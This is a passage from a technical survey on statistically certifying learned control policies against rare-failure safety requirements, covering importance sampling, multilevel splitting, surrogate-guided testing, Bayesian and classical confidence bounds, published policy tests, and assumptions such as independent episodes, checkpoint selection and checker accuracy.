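5. Multiply together the share of runs that succeeded at each stage.

For the drone, the score could be the tilt, with six levels rising to 20 degrees. If a run has a 10% chance of reaching each successive level, the probability of reaching 20 degrees is 0.1^6, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, the test uses 6,000 partial landings, and the estimate has a relative standard error of about 23% if the runs are independent. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million landings for the same precision. In practice, runs that start from the same saved state resemble each other, so the real error is probably larger.

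The choice of levels strongly affects efficiency, according to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026). If the levels are too far apart, no run reaches the next one and the estimate is zero. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) describes adaptive versions, which place the levels during the test according to how far the runs get. A good score for the drone would include height or the time left, because a tilt of 15 degrees is much more dangerous one metre above the pad than at 50 metres. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) derives scores automatically from a formal model, including its timers.

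Splitting works only if chance still affects the episode after it has started. In *VESPA*'s cart-pole task, the starting state determines everything that follows, so every copy of a saved state would repeat the same run. The tester must also be able to save and restore the whole simulation, including any memory inside the policy, so splitting cannot be used on real flights.

### Steering the tests with a surrogate model

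Cross-entropy and splitting both need a graded score, but some systems give only a success-or-failure result. Moss and colleagues studied a neural network that detects runways in camera images, and counted each missed runway as a failure. They fitted a Gaussian process as a surrogate, a statistical model that is fast to compute and predicts the chance of failure for untried inputs. The Gaussian process also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Each round of the method has four steps.

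1. Choose three new inputs: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between passes and failures, and one from a predicted failure region. Inputs that are more likely in real use get priority.
2. Run the real system on these inputs.
3. Refit the surrogate to all the results so far.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

For a system that always gives the same result for the same input, the final estimate comes from the surrogate. Moss and colleagues evaluated the surrogate on a 500 × 500 grid of inputs and added up the operating probability of the points where it predicted failure.

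They first tried the method on three artificial problems with known answers, using 999 runs for each. The table compares it with an otherwise identical method that chose inputs uniformly at random.

| Artificial problem | Relative error, guided inputs | Relative error, random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures far from normal conditions | 0.7% | 26% |
| Two square failure regions | 0.7% | 17% |
| Three rounded failure regions | 0.1% | 4.9% |

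Ordinary sampling found no failures in 252,500 runs on the first problem. Guided inputs helped less on the third problem, where an evenly spaced grid had an error of only 0.3%.

For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues varied the glide slope and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator. The detector failed in 571 of 999 runs, but the estimated failure probability was 0.0058, because most of those runs were in unlikely conditions. Ordinary sampling would have produced about six failures in as many runs. The true probability is unknown, so the accuracy of the estimate is also unknown. Moss and colleagues reported in 2023 that the method was supplementing the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

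They also tested how much each kind of input contributes, using 90 runs on the problem with two square regions. When they sampled only from predicted failure regions, 71% of the runs failed, but the estimate was off by 22%. With all three kinds of input, only 30% of the runs failed and the error fell to 3.6%. Trying to find as many failures as possible can therefore give a worse estimate of the failure probability.

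These results involve only two input variables, and 0.0058 is a high failure rate by safety standards. A landing in changing wind has far more variables, so a surrogate has much more space to cover. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) instead uses adaptive importance sampling and reports accurate estimates for probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. The drone's limit is one tenth of the smallest of these probabilities.

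### Why the Beta posterior no longer applies

The Beta posterior uses whole counts of passes and failures, but importance sampling gives failures different weights. In the gust example, 50 failures in 10,000 landings would suggest a failure rate of 0.5%, but that is the rate under the proposal, not in real use. Adding the weights instead gives 0.01 failures in 10,000 landings. Putting that number into the Beta formula would treat the test as 10,000 ordinary landings with almost no failures and discard the test's information about severe gusts.

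Testers often report the weighted estimate with an interval based on its standard error, as Moss and colleagues do for systems with random outcomes. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, and Budde and colleagues count such intervals as unsound. Such an interval would fail badly in the blinded camera case.

Dietrich and colleagues replace it with a bound that holds for any finite number of episodes. With probability at least 1 − β,

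failure probability ≤ Z + √(2V × ln(2/β) / N) + 7 × W × ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where Z is the weighted estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. They tested it on a simulated quadrotor with a conventional controller, using a million runs and β = 0.000001. The bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for ordinary sampling and a true rate of about 0.0137. The improvement was small because their model of the failure region missed some failures. In a simpler braking task for cars, the bound approached the true rate of 0.00845 much faster than the ordinary one did.

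The last term of the bound becomes a problem when failures must be very rare. With β = 0.05 and W = 2, it is about 17/N even if no episode fails. To bring it below one in a million, the tester needs about 17 million episodes, almost six times as many as the direct test needs.

A Bayesian tester can avoid weights by treating each type of landing separately. In the gust example,

failure probability = 0.0001 × (rate in severe gusts) + 0.9999 × (rate otherwise)

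and each rate has its own Beta posterior. With 50 failures in 5,000 severe-gust landings, the first part is at most 1.3 in a million with 95% probability. But 5,000 clean landings in ordinary weather only limit the second part to about 600 in a million. The importance sampling estimate looked precise because it treated the absence of failures in ordinary weather as if it were proof that none exist.

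### When none of this is enough

No proposal can remove this difficulty. Suppose the operating distribution consists of a million equally likely kinds of landing, and the drone always crashes in one kind and never in the others. A proposal that draws some kinds more often must draw others less often, so at least one kind has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn on each landing. If the drone crashes in that kind, the tester needs at least about 3 million landings for a 95% chance of seeing a crash.

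All the methods in this section therefore reduce the number of tests only if the tester knows something about where failures occur. Importance sampling assumes that the proposal covers them, splitting assumes that episodes pass through the chosen levels on the way to failure, and a surrogate assumes that similar inputs give similar results. The tester has to justify the assumption with engineering knowledge, because it can't be justified from the test results. Importance sampling also requires a formula for the operating distribution, which a log of past flights does not provide by itself.

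If the assumption is hard to defend, the tester can make a weaker claim, either by reporting the lower p_req that direct testing supports or by stating the assumption as a condition. For example, the tester could claim that the drone fails at most once in a million landings, provided it never crashes outside severe gusts. Conservative Bayesian inference can add evidence from outside the test, but only as far as the assessor's prior beliefs are justified.

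A partial proof can help much more. Suppose a proof covers 99.6% of the starting states, weighted by how often they occur. The remaining 0.4% may then fail at a rate of up to 1 in 4,000 without breaking the one-in-a-million limit, and about 12,000 clean episodes from those states are enough to show this. *VESPA* proved an average of 99.6% of the starting regions safe for its repaired policies on a task where a car must climb a hill. But a clean run from the unproven regions may be unlikely, since 98.6% of such regions before the repairs contained a start from which the car missed its goal.

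Such proofs require known dynamics. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a related approach that uses a safety certificate, a function of the state that marks out a region in which some controller can always keep the system safe. A safety filter overrides any action of the learned policy that would take the system out of this region, which protects the combined system even if the policy alone is unsafe. For systems with few state variables and known equations, they recommend classical numerical methods. For larger systems, or when the tester can only run the simulator, they recommend learning the certificate, often with a neural network. A learned certificate guarantees safety only if it has the required properties throughout the region, so it must also be verified.

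## What published tests of learned policies found

Four studies tested learned policies against a probabilistic requirement and reported enough detail to check. Two used the Beta posterior (Belzner and Wirsing; Jiang and Yang), and the other two used classical methods (GS and colleagues; Curcio and colleagues).

| Study and task | Requirement | Test episodes per policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
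| Belzner and Wirsing, Particle Dance | p ≥ 0.85, posterior confidence 0.98 | Up to 1,000 | Confidence rose during training, but some policies could still violate the requirement |
| Belzner and Wirsing, Obstacle Run | p ≥ 0.9, posterior confidence 0.98 | Up to 1,000 | Policies met the requirement easily |
| Jiang and Yang, landing | p ≥ 0.95, posterior confidence 0.95 | 30 to 100 | 1 of 12 approved, 2 undecided, 9 rejected |
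| GS and colleagues, three robot tasks | p ≥ 0.95, classical confidence 90% | 10,000 | 2 of 12 passed |
| Curcio and colleagues, cart-pole and quadrotor | p ≥ 0.99, classical confidence 99% | At least 459 for a pass (computed) | Policies trained together with the test passed, and all 8 ordinary ones failed |

### Using posterior confidence during training

In Particle Dance, the agent follows a particle subject to the collision limit. Each episode lasts 50 steps. The agent earns more reward the closer it stays to the particle, so reward and safety conflict.

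Belzner and Wirsing use a small neural network as the policy. They train it with an evolution strategy, which improves a network by trying random changes to it. Each round has five steps.

1. Make 20 copies of the network and add random noise to the weights of each.
2. Run one episode with each copy and record its total reward, its total safety cost and whether it passed.
3. Add the passes and failures to the running counts and compute the posterior confidence C.
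4. Compute the weight of reward, λ, from C.
5. Move the network towards the copies with high reward, in proportion to λ, and away from the copies with high cost, in proportion to 1 − λ.

The weight is

λ = max(0, C − c_req) / (1 − c_req)

With c_req at 0.98, λ is zero until C exceeds 0.98, so the network at first learns only to avoid collisions. λ is 0.5 when C is 0.99 and rises toward 1 as C approaches 1. If failures accumulate, C falls and training concentrates on safety again.

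The policy keeps changing during training, so C is only a training signal. To get a valid result, Belzner and Wirsing froze the network after every 1,000 training episodes and tested it on up to 1,000 new ones. Training took 60,000 episodes, so the 60 tests could have used up to 60,000 more.

The share of safe training episodes settled just above 0.85, and the confidence measured in the separate tests rose over time. The published curves average five training runs, so they do not show how many of the final policies would have been approved.

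This training method makes approval harder because it trades safety for reward until p is close to p_req. A policy with p = 0.86 meets the requirement, but it would need about 14,000 test episodes for a 90% chance of approval. A policy with p = 0.90 would need about 500. Testing is capped at 1,000 episodes, and a policy that reaches the cap can be approved only if about 87% of its episodes pass.

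A developer can avoid the problem by training for a stricter requirement than the one in the test. *READY or Not* (2026) measures how much this safety margin helps language-model agents that handle business cases and send uncertain ones to a human. The researchers used development data to choose each agent's threshold for asking a human, then tested the unchanged rule on new data with a 95% lower confidence limit. Adding a safety margin raised the share of rules that qualified from 46% to 95%.

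In Obstacle Run, the agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid to a corner while an obstacle moves at random. The agent loses one unit of reward with each step, so it gets the most reward by arriving quickly, which also leaves less time for a collision. The first policies were unsafe, but after 20,000 training episodes the policies easily exceeded the required 0.9. Early in training, C was lower than the confidence from the separate tests because C still included failures of earlier versions of the policy.

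Belzner and Wirsing also compared their method with one that ignores uncertainty. It replaces C with the observed pass rate p̂ and uses

λ = max(0, p̂ − p_req) / (1 − p_req)

Over 12 repetitions of Particle Dance, the non-Bayesian version produced policies that were safer than required but earned less reward than those from the Bayesian version. The paper concludes that the Bayesian version makes better use of the failures the safety requirement permits.

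The comparison does not establish that the posterior explains the better result, because the two formulas also set different levels of safety. Reward and safety count equally at a pass rate of 92.5% in the point-estimate formula, but at a C of 0.99 in the Bayesian formula, which takes a pass rate of only about 85.8% after 10,000 episodes. A point-estimate formula that switched to reward at 86% might have done as well.

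### Twelve landing controllers

Jiang and Yang trained controllers to land a simplified two-dimensional craft under random starting conditions, sensor noise and other disturbances. They used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). They saved the PPO controller after every million training steps up to ten million, and the SAC controller after one and two million. They then ran the same test on each of the 12 checkpoints, with a uniform prior and no verdict before episode 30.

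The table shows eight of them.

| Checkpoint | Success rate | Posterior confidence that p ≥ 0.95 | Verdict | Episodes before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 1 million steps | 41.3% | 0.0000 | Rejected | 30 |
| PPO, 2 million | 89.8% | 0.0123 | Rejected | 32 |
| PPO, 4 million | 78.9% | 0.0000 | Rejected | 30 |
| PPO, 7 million | 94.1% | 0.2415 | Undecided | 100 |
| PPO, 8 million | 87.2% | 0.0005 | Rejected | 30 |
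| PPO, 10 million | 95.7% | 0.5729 | Undecided | 100 |
| SAC, 1 million | 88.0% | 0.0016 | Rejected | 30 |
| SAC, 2 million | 99.0% | 0.9645 | Approved | 74 |

A tester who only compared success rates with 0.95 would have approved both the last PPO checkpoint and the last SAC checkpoint, but the posterior confidence is 0.57 for one and 0.96 for the other. A confidence of 0.57 corresponds to 96 passes in 100 episodes, which a policy slightly below the requirement could easily produce, while 0.96 corresponds to 99 passes.

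The minimum of 30 episodes worked well. Rejection at episode 30 requires at least four failures, so a controller with p = 0.96 has only about a 3% chance of being rejected then. The nine rejections came between episodes 30 and 32. The 12 tests took 548 episodes in total, instead of the 1,200 needed if each test had a fixed length of 100 episodes.

Two details in the results do not fit the stated method. The first is the approval at episode 74, which is impossible under the stated prior and thresholds, as explained earlier. Approving the controller is still justified if it passed 99 of 100 episodes, as the final confidence implies.

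100 episodes also cannot give a success rate of 95.7%, so either the success rates and the posterior confidences come from different sets of episodes, or the confidences use rounded rates. If the 95.7% came from 1,000 episodes, for example, the posterior confidence would be about 0.83 instead of 0.57.

### Reward and safety

The landing controllers' reward generally rose during training, but their safety did not improve steadily. The PPO controller's success rate fell from 94.1% to 87.2% between seven and eight million steps. A developer who tested an older checkpoint and then deployed the newest one could therefore deploy a worse policy than the one tested.

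GS and colleagues found a much larger gap between performance and safety. They tested policies for three simulated robots: a four-legged "ant" with a speed limit, and a car and a simpler "point" robot that both drive to a goal. For each robot, they trained four policies, using PPO, a related algorithm called TRPO, and a Lagrangian version of each. The Lagrangian versions penalise safety costs during training and increase the penalty when costs are too high. An episode failed if the policy did not complete the task or its safety cost exceeded 100.

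Nine of the 12 policies would have passed a test of the task alone, and five would have passed a test of safety alone. Only two passed the combined test. The ordinary TRPO policy for the ant failed its task in 1.5% of episodes but broke the safety limit in 99.8%.

The car policy trained with Lagrangian TRPO narrowly missed certification, with a failure rate of 4.6%. It would have passed each test separately and failed the combined test only because of the correction for nine noise settings. Without that correction, the upper confidence limit would be about 4.9% instead of 5.1%. The Beta posterior with a uniform prior would give about 0.97 confidence that the policy meets the requirement.

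The safety limit in these tests was also fairly lenient. The Lagrangian policies were trained with a cost limit of 25, a quarter of what the test allowed, and four of the six still failed. Fewer might have passed under the zero-cost rule.

Curcio and colleagues compared four versions of SAC on a cart-pole and a quadrotor. The versions reached similar total rewards in training, but none met the limit of one violation in 100 episodes. The table gives their violation rates for the smaller of two ranges of starting states.

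| Training method | Cart-pole violations | Quadrotor violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| SAC with a reward for stability | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| SAC with a Lagrangian safety penalty | 2.6% | 47.6% |
| SAC that corrects a conventional controller | 5.0% | 14.6% |

The Lagrangian penalty reduced violations on the cart-pole, but the quadrotor policy trained with it broke the rules more than five times as often as the one trained without it. In the tests by GS and colleagues, Lagrangian TRPO had the lowest combined failure rate for every robot, while Lagrangian PPO broke the ant's safety limit in 80% of episodes. Adding safety to the training objective is worth trying, but the trained policy still needs to be tested. GS and colleagues trained only one network for each combination, so their results provide little evidence about which algorithm is generally safer.

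A low pass rate can mean that the policy is bad or that the task is too hard for any policy. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, can distinguish these cases. Their networks drive a car across a grid map called Racetrack, where each attempt to accelerate or brake may fail at random. The researchers use sampled runs to estimate the chance of a crash or of reaching the goal. On maps of moderate size, they can also remove the network and use an exact model checker to compute the best result any policy could achieve.

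Gros and colleagues found networks that were highly unsafe, although the standard measures of learning did not reveal this. They used heat maps to show where on the track a network was unsafe and therefore where it needed more training. The network can remain a black box, but *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* points out that the method requires a formal model of the task that a computer can run, not just a simulator.

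Reward and safety do not always conflict, as Obstacle Run shows. But a tester cannot tell from reward alone whether they conflict in a particular task, and so has to measure safety separately.

### Training until the policy passes

Curcio and colleagues also developed an iterative method that combines training and verification, beginning with a small range of starting states.

1. Train the policy on a set of scenarios until it is safe in all of them.
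2. Test it on new random scenarios.
3. If any scenario causes a failure, add it to the training set, retrain the policy and start the test again from zero.
4. If the policy passes, enlarge the range of starting states and repeat.

The policy must also reach a minimum reward in every test scenario, so it cannot pass by staying safe without doing its task. The final policies passed the tests across a larger range than a mathematical proof covered, 6 times as large for the cart-pole and 224 times as large for the quadrotor.

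Restarting the test after each change to the policy is necessary, but repeated attempts still add risk because the 1% limit on passing by luck applies to each test separately. If 50 successive policies each just missed the requirement and each had a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 39%.

The comparison with SAC is also uneven, because the new method used far more computing power. Using 1,000 processor cores, it took about 2.5 hours to train the standard cart-pole policy and about 14 hours to train the quadrotor policy. Each SAC policy trained on a single core for about 4 or 10 hours. The results show that the loop can produce policies that pass, but SAC might have done better with similar computing power.

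### Noise and real hardware

GS and colleagues repeated their tests with noise in the policies' sensors and actions. Action noise made little difference, but sensor noise often raised failure rates sharply. The point robot's Lagrangian TRPO policy had passed with a failure rate of 2.9%. The rate was 3.0% with random noise at 10% of each action's range, and 68% when the sensors had the same level of noise as well. The car's ordinary PPO policy never failed its task without noise, but it failed in 70% of episodes with 5% sensor noise alone.

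They also calculated a guaranteed minimum for each policy's average reward, but these minimums were too low to be useful. One policy averaged 26.5 per episode over 10,000 episodes, yet its guaranteed minimum was −274. The bound assumes only that rewards lie within a stated range, so it becomes very loose when that range is wide. Counting passes and failures gave much tighter limits from the same episodes.

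Curcio and colleagues tested their verified policies on a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor, with and without wind from a powerful fan. The final policies completed the tasks. A conventional controller, which they had proved safe for a simplified model of the quadrotor, failed in the wind.

Policies from the first stage of training did worse, although they had also passed the statistical test for the smaller range of starting states. One policy could not stabilise the real cart-pole. Neither of the two quadrotor policies from this stage completed its course in a more realistic simulator, and one crashed. A policy can therefore pass at 99% confidence in one simulator and fail when the physics changes. Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified range helps to predict success on hardware, but the evidence is limited to two systems and a small number of runs.

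### Robots and language-model agents

Robotics researchers now often use Bayesian statistics to report results, but rarely to approve a policy. *Memory Without Curation*, for example, sets no required probability. Its overall results pool the counts from different tasks, which can hide a task that the policy performs badly.

Other robotics studies test whether one policy is better than another. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* gives the example of a new policy that succeeds 55% of the time and an older one that succeeds 45% of the time. A comparison could show that the new policy is better, but the new policy would still fail every safety requirement in this section. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such sequential comparisons to graded scores, which can reduce the number of trials needed compared with pass-or-fail results.

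*How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) is closer to an approval test. It studies policies that plan with a learned model of the world, and tests how much planning they can skip without losing much performance. The researchers run each episode with both full and reduced planning and record whether the reduction turned a success into a failure, turned a failure into a success, or made no difference. They then use a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes, to compute the posterior probability that the loss in success rate is within a set tolerance. The test accepts the first planning budget for which the evidence is strong enough.

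For language models, one run of the system on a prompt counts as an episode. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, run each prompt several times and give its pass rate a Beta posterior. They can then estimate how many prompts have a pass rate above a threshold such as 0.95, or the pass rate on the worst prompt.

A single run per prompt cannot show whether an agent answers each prompt reliably. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of answering each of 27 prompts correctly. One run would give about 16 correct answers, which could suggest that the agent answers those 16 prompts reliably, when it answers none of them reliably. The landing tests have a similar limitation, because their p is an average over starting conditions.

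Kher and colleagues save runs by choosing the prompt whose next result should most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts are above the threshold. On two sets of agent tasks, household chores in a text-based simulator and questions that require web searches, this took 43–44% fewer runs on average than spreading runs evenly across prompts. It offered little advantage on a set of 100 harmful requests, where the model behaved the same way on nearly every prompt.

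*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies Beta posteriors to systems of several language-model agents. It repeats the calculation with 32 priors and reports the range of the resulting average failure rates, which shows how much the answer depends on the prior. This range does not include the uncertainty from the limited number of test cases, so it can be narrow even when the failure rate is poorly known.

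### Does the stated confidence match the actual error?

If a test approves policies at a posterior confidence of 0.95, at most 5% of the approved policies should violate the requirement. None of the four main studies measured whether this kind of claim holds in practice. Jiang and Yang say they left calibration testing to future work. Belzner and Wirsing do not compare their verdicts with longer runs of the same policies. GS and colleagues use classical limits, whose mathematical guarantee depends on independent episodes and a fixed operating distribution.

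*How Much Planning Is Enough?* includes a partial check. After using the test to choose a planning budget, the researchers recalculated the posterior probability on 100 held-out episodes. This can reveal a large error, but small errors would go unnoticed because, if reduced planning changes the outcome of one episode in 20, the measured loss in success rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

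For a rough calculation, suppose the failure rates that GS and colleagues measured without noise in the 10,000-episode tests are the true ones, and a tester applies Jiang and Yang's rule to the same 12 policies.

| Policy | Failure rate | Chance of approval within 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, Lagrangian TRPO | 0.8% | 85% |
| Point robot, Lagrangian TRPO | 2.9% | 30% |
| Car, Lagrangian TRPO | 4.6% | 10% |
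| Point robot, Lagrangian PPO | 7.8% | 1% |
| Each of the other eight | 10.6% or more | Below 0.2% |

On average, the rule would approve 1.3 of the 12 policies, and about 1% of its approvals would be wrong, well within the 5% limit. The main weakness would be missed approvals, since three policies meet the requirement and the rule would usually approve only one of them.

The low error rate depends on most policies in this group being far below the requirement. With the same rule, the share of wrong approvals was 31% in the earlier example, where nine in ten policies had p = 0.94. If the car policy's true failure rate were slightly above 5%, the share here would rise to about 8%.

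To measure a 5% rate of wrong approvals directly, to within about 2 percentage points, researchers would need nearly 500 approved policies, and the landing study approved only one. They would also have to run each policy long enough after approval to determine its true p.

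## Assumptions that can invalidate the result

Posterior confidence depends only on the prior, p_req and the numbers of passes and failures. Two hundred successful landings with no failures therefore give a confidence above 0.9999 that p ≥ 0.95, even if the wind was the same in all 200. The result is valid only if one fixed policy produced all the episodes, nobody picked that policy for its lucky results, the episodes are independent, the test conditions match real use and the checker scores every episode correctly.

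### One fixed policy

Belzner and Wirsing's training algorithm calculates its confidence from episodes pooled across many different policies. They also warn of a feedback loop in which the confidence changes the policy, which then changes the next counts.

Pooled counts can hide a late decline in the pass rate. Suppose a drone policy passes 882 of its first 900 training landings, then an update lowers its pass probability p to 0.90 and it passes 90 of the next 100. The total of 972 passes in 1,000 gives a posterior confidence above 0.999 that p ≥ 0.95, although the current policy's p is only 0.90. A plot of the pass rate against the episode number can reveal such a change.

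The policy should be frozen before the first test episode, including the network's weights and anything else that affects its actions, such as input scaling and memory carried between episodes. Jiang and Yang count only episodes run after freezing, because training episodes can make a controller look better than it is. The test also needs new random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulator's random draws, because reusing training seeds could expose the policy to the same gusts it trained on.

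An update creates a new policy with its own p. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant software updates, which include further training and changes to a decision threshold. Old evidence still counts if the tester has a justified belief about how the update affected safety. Suppose the posterior confidence that the old version meets the requirement was 0.99, and the tester is 90% sure that the new version is at least as safe. The probability that the new version meets the requirement is then at least 1 − 0.01 − 0.10 = 0.89. This is below a c_req of 0.99, so the new version needs its own test episodes. If the developers retrained on failures from the old test, the new test must not reuse those scenarios, because they are now training data.

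### No selection of lucky candidates

Developers often save many checkpoints during training and submit the one that tests best. Suppose twelve checkpoints are all unfit and each has a 5% chance of false approval. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46

Jiang and Yang tested twelve checkpoints and approved one, without correcting for the number of candidates. Twelve independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a wrong approval, would produce at least one wrong approval 46% of the time. Their risk was probably far lower, because most of the other checkpoints were too poor to have much chance of passing. Even so, the approval would fail a strict correction. Dividing a 5% error allowance among twelve candidates leaves 0.4% for each, but a policy with p = 0.95 succeeds in at least 99 of 100 landings 3.7% of the time.

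Selection also biases the winner's observed pass rate upward. If all twelve checkpoints have p = 0.94 and each makes 100 landings, the best will pass about 97.5% of its landings on average. Its expected pass rate in new landings is still 94%.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the total false approval rate at 5% even if the tests are not independent. With p_req at 0.95 and a fixed-length test, each checkpoint then needs 107 clean landings instead of 59. Good policies also pass less often, with a checkpoint at p = 0.99 passing 34% of the time instead of 55%.

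A held-out final test usually needs fewer episodes. The developers compare the checkpoints however they like and choose one, which the tester then runs on new episodes. Fifty-nine clean landings are enough, however many candidates there were. If the chosen checkpoint fails, submitting the runner-up counts as a second attempt. A tester who wants to allow two attempts must split the error allowance between them, as with two planned checks of one test.

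If the prior treats checkpoints as unrelated, the posterior for one checkpoint does not depend on how many others the tester examined. But checkpoints from the same training run resemble each other, so eleven poor results are evidence about the twelfth checkpoint. A separate uniform prior for each checkpoint ignores that evidence.

### Independent episodes

Episodes that share a scenario tend to pass or fail together. Suppose the tester has 20 wind recordings and flies 10 landings through each. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results within a recording are. It is 0 if sharing a recording makes no difference and 1 if all ten landings always have the same result. With n landings in groups of m, the effective number of independent landings is about

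n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The table shows what 200 clean landings are worth, using this number in the Beta formula as an approximation.

| ρ | Effective number of landings | Posterior confidence that p ≥ 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | Above 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 105 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.66 |

A software mistake can have the same effect. If eight parallel simulators start from the same seed, 200 landings may contain only 25 different ones.

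Correlation between landings from the same recording tends to make failures cluster in a few recordings. If ten of 200 landings failed independently, the failures would be spread over about eight of the 20 recordings on average, so ten failures in a single recording would be a clear sign of correlation. A test without failures cannot show clustering, so it cannot be used to estimate ρ. The best remedy is to draw a new scenario for every episode. If that is impossible, the cautious choice is to count each recording as one trial that passes only if all its landings do.

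In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao extend conservative Bayesian inference to cover doubt about whether test runs are independent. Their model has two unknowns, the probability that a run fails and the probability that a run fails if the previous one did. If the second is higher than the first, the runs are positively correlated and failures come in streaks. The assessor states a prior probability that the runs are positively correlated.

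Even a small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly raise the failure-rate limit they support. In one example, 100,000 clean tests support an upper limit of 0.000047 at 99% confidence if the tests are independent. If the assessor gives positive correlation a prior probability of 0.35%, the same tests support an upper limit of only 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

More clean tests can even lower the confidence. Suppose the drone's p_req is 0.99, and the assessor is 90% sure that p ≥ 0.999 but assigns a 1% probability to positive correlation. Salako and Zhao's formula then gives these conservative confidences.

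| Clean episodes | Lowest posterior confidence that p ≥ 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 |
| 450 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 |
| 2,000 | 0.92 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 |

The confidence falls because the worst case includes a system whose p is just below 0.99 and in which every run has the same result as the one before. This system has about a 99% chance of recording no failures, however many runs are made. A policy with p = 0.999 and independent episodes has only a 0.7% chance of 5,000 landings without a failure.

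Perfect repetition is an extreme assumption, but Salako and Zhao give realistic causes of a misleading clean run, such as test cases that are all easy or a checker that does not register failures. More clean episodes from the same test cannot rule these out. A few failures can help, because a failure followed by successes shows that the results do not just repeat, but regaining confidence then takes much more testing. The tester can also run a deliberately bad policy through the same test. If that policy also passes, something is wrong with the scenarios or the checker.

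### Test conditions that match real use

The posterior describes p under the operating distribution the tester used. In the earlier example, p was 0.951 with 10% of landings windy. If 20% are windy in real use, p falls to 0.912 although the policy has not changed. The tester can estimate the pass rate separately for each kind of weather and recalculate p when the mixture changes.

Some real conditions may lie entirely outside the test. Suppose a known fraction u of real landings does, and the tester knows nothing about how the drone performs in them. In the worst case they all fail, so

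p in real use ≥ (1 − u) × p in tested conditions

To guarantee p_req in real use, the tester must therefore show that p in tested conditions is at least p_req / (1 − u). The table gives the effect for p_req = 0.95 and c_req = 0.99, with a uniform prior.

| Share of real landings outside the test | p needed in tested conditions | Clean landings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.950 | 89 |
| 1% | 0.960 | 111 |
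| 2% | 0.969 | 148 |
| 3% | 0.979 | 221 |
| 4% | 0.990 | 439 |
| 5% | 1 | No number is enough |

When the requirement is strict, even a small share of use in untested conditions can make the guarantee impossible. With the fleet's p_req of 0.9995, this happens once 1 landing in 2,000 takes place in such conditions. The operator can often avoid this by restricting use, for example by grounding the drone when the wind is stronger than any in the test.

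A simulator can also get the physics wrong in every episode. Curcio and colleagues tested two final cart-pole policies, one trained with added noise, and neither broke a safety rule in simulated verification. On the real cart-pole, starting 10 centimetres from the target, the noise-trained policy settled after 58 time steps and the other after 770. Even a more realistic simulator can miss such differences. Their three quadrotor controllers performed about equally well in the manufacturer's simulator, but the conventional one later failed in wind from a fan.

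Bounding the gap between simulated and real pass rates with matched landings takes at least as many real flights as testing the real pass rate directly. If simulated and real verdicts differ in at most a fraction d of matched landings, the real p is at least the simulated p minus d. Showing at 95% confidence that d is at most 4% takes 74 matched landings without a disagreement, while showing directly that the real p is at least 0.95 takes only 59 real landings without a failure. Simulation can reduce the number of real flights if the tester has other evidence that the simulator is accurate, or that it is at least as demanding as reality.

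Logs from real use avoid the simulator problem, but they may leave out important details. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 study uses "data fidelity" to mean how much of this detail the logs capture, and does not deal with differences between test and deployment conditions. They consider a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car's safety system should intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and a low-fidelity log records that it failed but not which error it made.

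Ignoring the type of error makes no difference to the conservative confidence if there are no failures, but it can make an enormous difference after one. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who ignores the type of error needs about 10 billion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who considers it needs about 10 trillion. With weaker prior knowledge, no number of further correct decisions is enough to regain that confidence.

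The more detailed record leads to a more cautious result because a good monitor might almost never make one of the two errors, so an error of that type is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the log does not record the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible division of the failures between the two types and using the lowest. Recording the type from the start is easier.

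### A correct pass-or-fail check

Suppose the drone's true probability of a successful landing, p, is 0.90, but the checker reads the tilt once a second instead of 50 times and misses 70% of failed landings. In 1,000 landings, about 100 fail and the checker records about 30 of them. The recorded pass rate is then about 97%, which puts the posterior confidence that p ≥ 0.95 above 0.99, and more landings with the same checker would raise that confidence further. The tester therefore approves a drone that fails twice as often as the requirement allows.

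If the checker catches a known share k of failures and raises no false alarms, the tester can find the true failure rate by dividing the recorded rate by k. With k = 0.3, a 5% limit on the true failure rate becomes a 1.5% limit on the recorded rate, and the shortest test at a c_req of 0.99 rises from 89 clean landings to 304. False alarms delay approval of a good policy by making it look worse, but they do not make an unsafe policy look safe.

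An audit can reveal that a checker is missing failures. In the example, about 70 of the 970 recorded passes are really failures, so a careful review of 60 randomly chosen passes has about a 99% chance of finding at least one. Reviewing only the recorded failures would find none of them.

To measure k, the tester can run the checker on traces with known violations. If it catches all the violations in a set of 100, its miss rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. This estimate applies to real violations only if the planted ones resemble them. Testing with 100 slow, obvious tilts would not reveal that the checker misses brief ones.

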